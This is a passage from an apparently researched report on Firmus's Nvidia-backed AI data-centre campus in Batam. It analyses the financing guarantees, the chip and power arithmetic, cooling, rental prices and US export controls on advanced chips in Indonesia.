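Much of the US$25 billion to US$30 billion may therefore be Nvidia's own commitment. Firmus could fairly count a commitment to rent chips for six years at a fixed price as an offtake agreement. Such a commitment would also explain how Firmus could speak of six years of committed revenue from a campus for start-ups, many of which will not sign two-year contracts.

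Nvidia's commitments under all its AI cloud agreements totalled US$36 billion on 26 July 2026, which is more than Firmus's estimate. The estimate would take up most of that total, but Firmus also had most of the chips that Nvidia had announced under the model. The only other partner that Nvidia named was Sharon AI, with up to 40,000 chips. If the two companies accounted for the whole US$36 billion, Nvidia had promised about US$171,000 per chip, which is within the range of US$147,000 to US$176,000 per chip implied by Firmus's estimate.

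The match may be a coincidence. Nvidia called the two companies "among the first" partners, so others may share the US$36 billion. Nishball and colleagues give an example with an average floor of US$2.36 an hour, which they consider low. At that price, the same sum would cover about 290,000 chips. If Firmus's floor is that low, a good part of its forecast must come from real customers. But the forecast does not show that start-ups have already promised to spend US$25 billion in Batam.

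### One default, with and without Nvidia

An example with invented figures shows what the support changes. Suppose Firmus buys servers for US$100 million, using US$30 million of its own money and a six-year loan of US$70 million at 6.5 per cent. The loan payments are about US$14.5 million a year, and the building, electricity and staff cost another US$8 million a year. A start-up agrees to rent everything for six years at US$40 million a year but goes bankrupt after two. Rents have fallen by then, and no new customer will pay more than US$18 million a year.

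In the version with support, Nvidia has promised to rent the servers for US$27 million a year if Firmus asks it to, and Nvidia receives 40 per cent of any rent above that amount. The loan is the same in both versions to keep the comparison simple. Without Nvidia's support, a real lender would probably charge more or refuse to lend.

| Invented figures, US$ million a year | Without Nvidia | With Nvidia |
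|---|---|---|
| **Years 1 and 2:** rent from the start-up | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Nvidia's share | 0 | −5.2 |
| Building, electricity and staff | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Loan payments | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Left for Firmus | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| **Years 3 to 6:** rent | 18.0 (new customer) | 27.0 (Nvidia) |
| Building, electricity and staff | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Loan payments | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Left for Firmus | −4.5 | 4.5 |

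Without Nvidia's support, Firmus is US$4.5 million short in each of the last four years and must find a total of US$18 million elsewhere or default on the loan. Over the six years, it gets back only US$17 million of the US$30 million it put in. With the support, it makes every payment and gets back US$42.6 million. But the support is expensive if the start-up pays for all six years, because Firmus then gives Nvidia US$31.2 million.

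The lender gains the most certainty. Even if Nvidia were the only customer from the first day, Firmus would have US$19 million a year after running costs, or 1.3 times the loan payments. According to Nishball and colleagues, that is the minimum banks look for in these deals, and banks calculate it assuming that Nvidia is the only customer. Firmus would do badly in that case, getting back US$27 million of its US$30 million, so it still has good reason to look for customers who pay more.

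The default in the example costs Nvidia less than it seems to. Nvidia pays US$108 million over four years for computing with a market value of US$72 million, a loss of US$36 million. But it has already received US$10.4 million from its share of the rent, and it made a profit on the original sale. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 per cent for the quarter to October 2026, so if the US$100 million all went on its products, it earned about US$75 million before overheads. It would lose money overall only if the computing became nearly worthless.

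The example depends on the form of Nvidia's support. If Nvidia had guaranteed only the rent that Firmus owes DayOne, DayOne would be paid but the chip lender would still face a shortfall. A promise to rent chips, like a take-or-pay clause, probably would not help if the campus opened late, so lenders to Firmus still have to judge whether it can build and run the site.

### Nvidia's other arrangements

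Sharon AI is the closest comparison, having signed the same new type of contract as Firmus. It initially planned to deploy up to 40,000 GB300 chips, and NVIDIA has since put the figure at up to 68,000 GPUs. The Batam campus would still be two and a half times as large, which makes it an unusually big test of this type of contract.

Nvidia also supports customers in ways that do not involve renting chips. Its filing and later statements describe four kinds of support, whose limits differ greatly.

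| Arrangement | What Nvidia promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | To rent capacity that neoclouds do not sell to others | US$36 billion |
| Lease guarantees for neoclouds | To pay their data centre rent if they default | US$3.5 billion |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's site in Ohio | To pay part of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaults | US$105 billion |
| Financing platforms with six investment firms | In some cases, to support the later value of the hardware | Up to 25 per cent of each project |

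Neoclouds whose leases Nvidia has guaranteed have placed US$712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, to cover part of what Nvidia might have to pay. Firmus has not said whether it had to provide similar security for Batam.

The Ohio agreement, signed in August 2026, is much larger but more cautious in some respects. Nvidia's guarantees take effect in stages as the builder completes each of nine phases, and they end if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia hardware. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Kress added in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If Nvidia attached similar conditions to its promise to Firmus, Firmus could not use the promise to start the project.

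Nvidia may also influence who rents the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report claiming that Nvidia had told neoclouds to lease only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the programme. A right of approval would make sense for a company that shares the revenue and covers the losses, but it would leave Firmus with less control over its own business than its announcement implies.

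### Is the financing circular?

Critics of these deals argue that Nvidia is paying for demand for its own chips. In Firmus's case, Nvidia bought shares in the company, sells it hardware, and has promised support that persuades others to lend Firmus money for more of that hardware. Nvidia is probably also the customer of last resort, which may be its most important role.

Lenders typically finance 70 to 80 per cent of a neocloud's hardware, so one that raises US$100 million by selling new shares can buy US$333 million to US$500 million of hardware. If Nvidia buys the shares and supplies most of the hardware, it records several times its investment as sales. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent helped finance their customers in a similar way in the late 1990s, and lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

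Figures from Tunguz (2026), a venture capital investor, make the charge plausible for Nvidia as a whole. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13 per cent from the previous quarter, while its sales to other data centre customers grew by 25 per cent. It also held US$101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds. The trend continued in the next quarter, when sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises almost tripled from a year earlier to US$47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those sales made up 44 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

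Tunguz also points out that Nvidia's customers were taking longer to pay, 60 days on average, up from 45, and owed it US$63 billion. This is weaker evidence about neoclouds because five direct customers owed 70 per cent of that money, and Nvidia's direct customers include server manufacturers and the largest cloud companies. Nvidia has also said that it reserves its longer payment terms for buyers with strong credit.

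Nvidia answered the charge when it announced its financing platforms in August. It said that demand came from a wide range of AI companies, and that outside investors would examine each project's customers and cash flow for themselves. As evidence of demand, it cited rents for the H100, a chip it launched in 2022. The hourly rent on a one-year contract rose from about US$1.70 in October 2025 to about US$2.35 in March 2026. This is a good argument, because Nvidia adds to the supply of computing when it helps neoclouds buy chips, and that should push rents down. Rents for an old chip rose anyway, so demand must have been strong.

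The argument about outside investors is weaker for Batam. Nvidia was defending a scheme in which it supports at most a quarter of a project, and it contrasted this with arrangements where it provides more support. Firmus's agreement is probably one of those arrangements. A bank that sizes its loan by assuming Nvidia pays the rent has mainly checked Nvidia's credit. Nishball and colleagues report that the best lenders also examine a neocloud's customers and pricing, though Nishball's firm sells advice to such lenders and has an interest in saying so.

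Firmus came closest to replying when Tim Rosenfield, its joint chief executive, spoke to Bloomberg at the time the Batam deal was announced. He said the volatility of AI shares was "largely irrelevant" to how the company was building its business, which it based on customer demand and "contracts that we're closing", The Next Web reported. He was answering a question about markets, not Nvidia's role, and his reply would settle the matter only if most of those contracts were with companies that can pay without Nvidia's help.

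Nvidia can afford its promises. The US$36 billion in AI cloud agreements is little more than half of its net income for the quarter to October 2026, which was US$65.3 billion. The danger for its shareholders is that a fall in demand for AI computing would hurt Nvidia in several ways at once: it would sell fewer chips, its shares in neoclouds would lose value, its revenue share would disappear and it would have to rent computing that nobody else wanted.

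*‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report in November that Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, was expected to rein in its financing of customers, and that Jensen Huang had begun to pull back before he left the post. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, so Kress's plans may matter less than his. Despite the reported pullback, Nvidia was in talks to invest further in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*.

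The Batam deal is circular in that Nvidia's promise probably enables purchases of its chips that lenders would otherwise refuse to finance. Whether that is harmful depends on who uses the chips and where their money comes from. If start-ups rent most of them at prices well above Nvidia's floor, and pay with money from their own customers, Nvidia will have corrected a fault in the lending market and earned a fee for it. If they pay with money that Nvidia invested in them, the chip sales are much less solid. This is a real possibility, because Nvidia's financing backed a record 129 venture deals, according to Dina.

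Nvidia's accounts should give part of the answer once the campus has been running for a few quarters. A fall in its commitments to neoclouds would be ambiguous, because they shrink whether Nvidia or other customers use the capacity. Its revenue-sharing income would be a better guide, because under a contract like the one Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia earns a share only when someone else pays more than the floor.

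## The planned hardware and what 360 megawatts and 170,000 chips imply

### Grace Blackwell, Vera Rubin and Vera

In its June announcement, Firmus named three Nvidia platforms for Batam: Grace Blackwell, Vera Rubin and Vera. Blackwell and Rubin are successive generations of GPU. Grace and Vera are central processors, or CPUs, which run ordinary software and supply the GPUs with work.

Nvidia sells both generations of GPU in a rack called the NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Fast links join the GPUs so that one large AI model can run across all of them. TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* gives a power draw of 132 kilowatts for a rack of GB200s, the first Grace Blackwell product. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5* gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for a rack of GB200s or the newer GB300s.

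A Vera Rubin rack holds the same number of chips but needs far more power. The Bitcoin-mining data site Hashrate Index lists about 190 kilowatts at an energy-saving setting and 230 at full performance. Server maker GIGABYTE's page *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240.

Vera also comes in a rack with up to 256 CPUs and no GPUs. NVIDIA markets this rack for AI agents and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An agent that writes software, for example, needs CPUs to run and test its code.

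Firmus wrote that the 170,000 accelerators were spread "across" all three platforms, but one of these is the Vera CPU, which is not an AI accelerator in the usual sense. Firmus's headline and NVIDIA both called the accelerators GPUs. Any CPUs in that total would use much less power than GPUs and earn less rent.

### Nvidia DSX and HyperCube

Nvidia DSX is a set of designs and software for building and running a data centre. NVIDIA (2026) announced the full platform on 31 May, four weeks before the Batam deal. Its reference design provides a tested layout for each generation of chips, from the network to the building's structure. DSX Sim models the site in software so that engineers can find problems, such as an undersized pump, before installation. DSX OS runs the finished site, scheduling work and dealing with faulty machines.

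Another component, DSX MaxLPS, lets an operator run up to 40 per cent more GPUs on the same power supply, according to Nvidia. This works because the last few per cent of a chip's speed take a disproportionate amount of electricity. With 40 per cent more GPUs on a fixed supply, each gets about 71 per cent as much power. If each still ran at 90 per cent of full speed, the site would do 26 per cent more work. This would suit Batam, where electricity is limited, but Firmus would first have to buy 40 per cent more chips, which would also benefit Nvidia.

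Firmus describes its HyperCube as a module of 32 NVL72 racks, or 2,304 GPUs, so 170,000 GPUs would need 74 modules. Nvidia provides the racks and the general blueprint. According to Firmus's website, Firmus designs the module's cooling and power distribution, and its AI FactoryOS software controls power, cooling and chips as one system.

Much of what DSX offers is also available to Firmus's competitors. Nvidia named eight cloud companies that were deploying Sim, MaxLPS and OS, including Firmus, CoreWeave and Nebius. HyperCube may still be better than its competitors' designs, but Firmus built it to Nvidia's blueprints, so the designs probably have much in common.

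Two Nvidia features could help Batam's small grid supply the campus. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they often pause and restart together, which makes the site's power demand swing sharply. Nvidia's newest racks contain capacitors that soften these swings, according to an NVIDIA datasheet. DSX Flex can also reduce a site's computing when the grid is short of power. The campus would need more power than the grid's whole reserve, so PLN Batam could supply it much more easily if the campus could cut its load on request. Nvidia did not include Flex among the components it listed for Firmus in May.

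### Liquid cooling near the equator

In Nvidia's racks, a mixture of three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol flows through metal plates attached to the chips. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Rubin chips can work with liquid that arrives at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Heat exchangers carry the heat outdoors, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

The liquid's high temperature is an advantage in Batam. Dry coolers work only if the outdoor air is cooler than the liquid. Afternoons in Batam usually reach 31 to 33°C, so the air can cool the liquid to 45°C all year. Dry cooling is harder in desert cities such as Phoenix, where summer afternoons can be as hot as the liquid.

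Humidity hardly affects dry coolers. It limits evaporative cooling towers, because water evaporates more slowly into moist air. In rooms full of chilled air, moisture also condenses on cold surfaces, but it does not condense on pipes at 45°C.

Grace Blackwell racks benefit less than Vera Rubin racks, which have no fans. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs in a Grace Blackwell rack, but fans cool the other parts, and the air for those fans has to be fairly cool. In a hot climate, that normally requires chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The more Grace Blackwell racks Firmus installs, the more electricity it will use for cooling.

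DayOne's earlier buildings in Batam, at Nongsa, instead use evaporative cooling towers, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026). Repeating that design at five times the scale would be a serious mistake on an island with water shortages.

### The evidence for Firmus's efficiency claims

Firmus claims that its liquid cooling uses up to 60 per cent less energy than conventional air-cooled sites, though The Next Web, which reported the claim, cautioned that the savings may not hold at scale. Better cooling alone cannot cut a typical site's total energy use by that much. A site with a PUE of 1.1 would use 60 per cent less energy for the same computing only if the older site had a PUE of 2.75, far above the world average of about 1.5. The 60 per cent figure must either cover only cooling energy or include gains from better chips.

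Some of Firmus's older claims no longer apply because it has since adopted "direct-to-chip" cooling, which uses metal plates and is the method in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Firmus had advertised that its earlier immersion-cooled system delivered 45 per cent more computing per unit of energy than a traditional data centre. It had also promised costs up to 30 per cent below those of direct-to-chip designs.

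Firmus lists a 2024 award from Data Center Dynamics for best infrastructure deployment and a place in SemiAnalysis's top three GPU clouds the same year, but neither is a measurement of electricity use. Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority (MPA) agreed to study seawater cooling with Firmus, which shows interest in the company's engineering but doesn't yet provide results.

The best evidence that Firmus can work in this climate is a 3-megawatt GPU site it built in a former basement car park in Singapore. The Batam campus would have 120 times the power capacity.

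DC Tuas, a newly opened data centre in Singapore, also uses direct-to-chip cooling and has a PUE of 1.25. JTC, Singapore's government agency for industrial land, calls it the most efficient multi-tenant data centre in the region. Firmus's target of 1.1 or below would be a large improvement. Racks without fans make the target more plausible than it would have been a few years ago, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a tropical campus of this size.

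### Do 170,000 GPUs fit into 360 megawatts?

Dividing 360 megawatts by 170,000 chips gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, which has to cover the chip itself and its share of the CPUs, network and storage. If 360 megawatts is the power for the whole site, the 2.1 kilowatts also has to cover cooling.

Epoch AI estimates that Firmus's GB300 chips in Melbourne need about 2.2 kilowatts each, so 170,000 of them would need about 370 megawatts, close to the planned 360. The same number of Vera Rubin GPUs would need much more. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard unit of 1,152 GPUs that needs a 5-megawatt supply, or 4.3 kilowatts per GPU. The racks account for 3.2 kilowatts of that, and the rest is for other equipment and spare capacity. If the supply also covers cooling, the IT power per GPU would be somewhat lower.

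The table shows how many GPUs would fit if Firmus used only one type. The last column assumes that 360 megawatts is site power and that the PUE is 1.25, which would leave 288 megawatts for the computers.

| Type of GPU and what the power covers | Power per GPU | GPUs in 360 MW | GPUs in 288 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, with surrounding equipment | 2.2 kW | 162,000 | 129,000 |
| Vera Rubin, rack only, energy-saving setting | 2.6 kW | 136,000 | 109,000 |
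| Vera Rubin, rack only, Supermicro's figure | 3.2 kW | 114,000 | 91,000 |
| Vera Rubin, Supermicro's full supply | 4.3 kW | 83,000 | 66,000 |

Even the most favourable case gives fewer than 170,000 chips, and a campus equipped through 2027 and 2028 would normally contain many Rubin chips. The shortfall could have several explanations.

Firmus may have included CPUs in its count of 170,000 chips. Each NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so that many chips would fill about 1,570 racks and include about 113,000 GPUs. If half the racks were GB300 and half Vera Rubin, they would need about 370 megawatts, close to the announced figure. Separate racks of Vera CPUs would also reduce the average power per chip.

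Firmus may also have counted the two large chips in each Rubin GPU separately. Nvidia used to do this, which is why it called its Vera Rubin rack the NVL144. The 170,000 chips would then be 85,000 GPUs, and a campus filled with Rubin would need about 370 megawatts. But by 2026 Nvidia had returned to counting each two-chip package as one GPU, which makes this explanation less likely.

The word "GPUs" could also be meant literally. 170,000 GPUs would fit into 360 megawatts of IT power if about two-thirds were Grace Blackwell and MaxLPS delivered its full 40 per cent gain on both generations. That mix would be an odd purchase for a company still taking deliveries in 2028, when Grace Blackwell will be an old product.

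The best explanation is that the 170,000 chips include CPUs, because this fits both the 360 megawatts and Firmus's own mention of Vera. The arithmetic doesn't prove this, since "up to 170,000" may be a limit on orders that Firmus never expects to reach. A full campus would probably hold 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs, with the lower half of that range more likely if most are Rubin.

The 360 megawatts are probably IT power. DayOne's 450-megawatt contract would then allow for a PUE of 1.25, the same as at DC Tuas and the target for a new AI campus near Jakarta, according to AAP's *Digital Edge Secures Indonesia's Largest Data Center Green Loan of US$665 Million*. The chip count also suggests this, since it would be even harder to explain if the 360 megawatts had to cover cooling too.

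### The delivery schedule

Most reports give the first quarter of 2027 as the opening date. Quartz attributed that date to Firmus, and Dina repeated it in September 2026. Firmus did not specify a quarter in its written announcement, saying only that the agreement covers chips "through 2027 and 2028".

The end date is less clear. The News International's *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report, said that deliveries would run from the first quarter of 2027 to the start of 2028. Firmus's wording would allow deliveries until December 2028. Both could be true if the last chips arrive in January 2028, but finishing then would require much faster work than finishing in December.

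Finishing in about 12 months would mean installing around 14,000 chips a month, or nearly 200 racks if all the chips were GPUs. Firmus would have to complete the equivalent of its Melbourne project roughly every six weeks. Taking two years would halve the rate to about 100 racks a month.

DayOne's campus in Johor suggests that the slower schedule is more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus grew from 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 473 megawatts in early October 2026. At that rate, DayOne would need about 18 months to add 360 megawatts, so a campus that opened in early 2027 would reach that capacity in the second half of 2028. Johor also had an advantage, because DayOne had started clearing the land in 2023.

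The payment dates are consistent with an early start. Sean reports that up to US$550 million in advance payments for Batam's chips fall due by December 2026. A buyer would not normally agree to pay so soon for chips it did not expect for another year.

### Rent per chip-hour

Firmus's forecast of US$25 billion to US$30 billion implies a price of US$2.80 to US$3.36 per chip-hour if all 170,000 chips run continuously for six years. Six years contain about 52,600 hours, so the chips would supply 8.9 billion chip-hours in total.

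The true average must be higher because the chips will not all arrive on the first day. The average also depends on whether the "first six years of the partnership" began with the announcement in June 2026 or will begin when the campus opens. The figures in the table are based on customers renting every chip from the day it arrives.

| Delivery and starting point | Average working time per chip | Rent per chip-hour |
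|---|---|---|
| All chips at the opening in early 2027 | 6 years | US$2.80–3.36 |
| Steady deliveries during 2027 | 5.5 years | US$3.05–3.66 |
| Steady deliveries during 2027 and 2028 | 5 years | US$3.36–4.03 |
| The same, but six years counted from mid-2026 | 4.5 years | US$3.73–4.48 |

If the campus has only 113,000 GPUs and the CPUs bring in no separate revenue, the figure in the third row rises to between US$5.04 and US$6.04 per GPU-hour. That range would be unsurprising for a mix of GB300 and Rubin, since customers will pay more for faster chips.

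The closest comparison is another contract in Batam. Gorilla Technology (2026) announced in June that a customer with a high credit rating would rent about 1,000 B300 servers at the NeutraDC site for five years. The B300 is a Blackwell GPU like the one in Firmus's GB300 systems. Gorilla expected about US$1.3 billion in revenue from those servers. A standard B300 server has eight GPUs, so the rent is about US$3.71 per GPU-hour. Firmus's forecast is in the same range, even though start-ups usually pay more than customers with high credit ratings.

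Comparing revenue per megawatt avoids the uncertainty about the number of chips. Firmus's forecast works out to between US$11.6 million and US$13.9 million a year for each of its 360 megawatts, or up to US$16.7 million if deliveries are steady over two years. If Gorilla's GPUs use as much power as Firmus's in Melbourne, Gorilla's contract would bring in about US$14.6 million per megawatt a year. The price implied by Firmus's forecast is therefore reasonable, although Gorilla's figure is also an expectation, announced by a company with an interest in promoting its shares.

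Rents on the short-term market were much higher in late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave US$10.85 an hour for a B300 and US$9.52 for the slightly older B200 on 28 November. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on a TechCrunch report, gave two lower indexes for the B200, US$8.92 from the data company Ornn and US$6.62 from SemiAnalysis. Both had risen over the previous three months.

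These prices are not a forecast for six years. Long contracts usually cost less per hour because the customer takes on the risk that rents will fall, and new chips make old ones less valuable every year. If a GPU rents for US$6 an hour in its first year and the price then falls by a quarter annually, it earns US$1.42 an hour in the sixth year and averages US$3.29 over the six years. Firmus could therefore average close to its forecast even if its first-year rent were well below the current market.

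Prices showed some signs of weakening. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from US$15.50 an hour to about US$11. That is still around three times what Firmus needs on average. A fall in rents before 2029 or 2030 is the larger danger, because most of the forecast revenue would still be to come.

Firmus's intended customers also depend on the price of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes, because many AI companies charge by the token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. Since the other indexes show rents rising, token prices must have fallen. A start-up that rents GPUs and charges by the token therefore earns less for each token while paying more for each hour of computing. It can keep its margin only if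 its software or a newer chip produces more tokens per hour.

### How large the campus would be

Chip counts are a poor way to compare sites because a new GPU can do several times as much work as an old one. Researchers instead use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates this number from how many 8-bit arithmetic operations the site's chips can perform per second.

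The obvious local comparison is Oracle's site, in the three buildings that DayOne developed at Nongsa. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 72 megawatts of IT power and B200 and B300 chips equivalent to about 84,000 H100s. With the same computing capacity per megawatt, the Firmus campus would have the equivalent of about 420,000 H100s at 360 megawatts, five times as many as Oracle's site.

Rubin would raise that total. Hashrate Index lists one Vera Rubin rack at 2.5 exaflops, or 2.5 billion billion operations a second, for training with 4-bit numbers. If the chips run at half that speed with 8-bit numbers, each would match nearly nine H100s. At Supermicro's full power figure, the campus could fit 83,000 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to about 720,000 H100s. A mixed campus would fall between the two estimates, so the uncertain chip count affects its computing capacity less than it might seem.

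Nvidia claims a much larger gain from newer chips than Epoch AI's figures for Johor imply. CRN Asia's *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center* repeats Nvidia's statement that the GB200 delivers 25 times the performance of air-cooled H100s for the same power. In Epoch AI's figures, the first two Johor buildings, from the H100 era, need about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the last four need about 0.8. Nvidia's figure probably describes the response speed of one very large model, which benefits greatly from the links between 72 GPUs, while Epoch AI's measures raw arithmetic.

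The Johor campus is also the strongest regional rival. It already has about 584,000 H100-equivalents, so Firmus would need a large share of Rubin chips to overtake it in computing capacity, though Batam would still use less power than Johor. Firmus's description of Batam as "among the largest" AI developments in Asia-Pacific is fair for the finished campus. The largest American projects are much bigger, with OpenAI, xAI and Meta all planning sites of about a gigawatt or more for 2026, nearly three times the size of Batam.

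Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Oracle's site at US$2.7 billion and that of the Johor campus at US$17.9 billion, or about US$38 million per megawatt for each. At that rate, a 360-megawatt campus would cost around US$13.5 billion, including the buildings that DayOne is responsible for. That is about half the revenue Firmus expects over six years, but nearly all of the money has to be spent in the first two.

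## US export rules and Nvidia chips in Indonesia

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia has needed a licence from the US Commerce Department, unless the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Firmus is not American, so its chips for Batam almost certainly need a licence. They did not need one in June, when Firmus announced the campus.

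The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. BIS rules cover Nvidia's chips even when factories in Asia make them, because the chips depend on American technology. The November rule is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it.

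### From the buyer's headquarters to the destination

Before November, whether exporters needed a licence depended mainly on the buyer. They needed one to send advanced chips to China and certain other countries, but Indonesia was not among them. They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries Group D:5, which includes China and Hong Kong. Exporters therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's Indonesian subsidiary, but not to supply an Australian company in Indonesia.

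The Biden administration tried to replace this system in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Most countries, including Indonesia, would have had a basic quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved operators could have obtained more. The finished Batam campus would probably have the computing power of at least 420,000 H100s. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

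That left some doubt about whether the older headquarters test still applied. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it did, and that the agency had suspended only destination-based licences, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026). So when Firmus announced the Batam data centre, an Australian buyer could take any number of Nvidia chips to Indonesia without a licence.

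In November BIS formally withdrew the diffusion rule, but in the same document it created the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wrote that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Any relief Firmus got from the end of the diffusion rule was therefore temporary.

The licence requirement has made Batam less competitive with Australia, which is exempt, but not with Johor or Singapore, where it also applies. American companies now also have an advantage within Batam. If Oracle owns the chips in DayOne's buildings at Nongsa, exporters can send Oracle more without a licence as long as they report the shipments to BIS.

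### Importing chips, moving them to China and renting them out

The rules differ for bringing chips into Indonesia, moving them on to China, and letting a Chinese company use them over the internet.

| Activity | June 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending chips to Indonesia | Licence only if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US |
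| Moving the chips from Indonesia to China | Licence | Licence |
| Renting a Chinese company remote use of chips in Indonesia | Generally no licence | Licence above a fairly low threshold |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on exports to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's older H200. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The change does not cover Grace Blackwell or Vera Rubin systems, so it would not help anyone who wanted to move them from Batam to China.

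Remote use was the largest gap in the old rules. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in another country and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule is meant to bring controls on remote use closer to those on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

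BIS did this by controlling the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, including Australia. If a data centre takes on such a customer after installing the chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence. BIS decides these applications case by case.

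The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. About 200 of the newer GB300 chips, or three racks, are enough. The Batam campus would have more than a thousand racks, so even one small Chinese customer could bring the campus under the rule.

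Firmus could not necessarily avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. BIS adds up the computing that a customer receives across data centres that are linked to share work and data as a single system. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social network. A Chinese company could still rent thousands of GPUs to run a video feed, but would need a licensed data centre to train a large language model.

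### Chinese companies and Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

The best-known case in Indonesia is in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips there. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought the chips, and the arrangement appears to have been legal at the time. Today the exporter would need a licence, both because Indosat is not American and because INF Tech's share of the computing would be several times the threshold.

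Malaysia and Thailand seem to matter more to Chinese developers than Indonesia does. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies train AI models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, added Singapore in his opening statement on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was citing reports rather than his committee's findings, and he did not name Indonesia.

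Data centres that already rent significant computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS also claimed in the rule that some earlier arrangements were less clearly legal than the industry had believed. Morrison Foerster calls this claim contestable, but it creates a risk for companies that relied on BIS's old advice.

Smuggling is a separate problem because it puts the chips themselves in China. At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he told Scott he regretfully believed smugglers were moving computers "with our chips in it". Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied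 with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's admission about smuggling is strong evidence because it went against Nvidia's interest. His account of Megaspeed is weaker evidence because he had an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, though he denied giving her sensitive information.

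### Bills in Congress

Congress was still considering further chip controls when Huang testified. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help detect chips moved from Batam to China, but not a Chinese customer using them remotely, since the chips would still be in Batam. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries.

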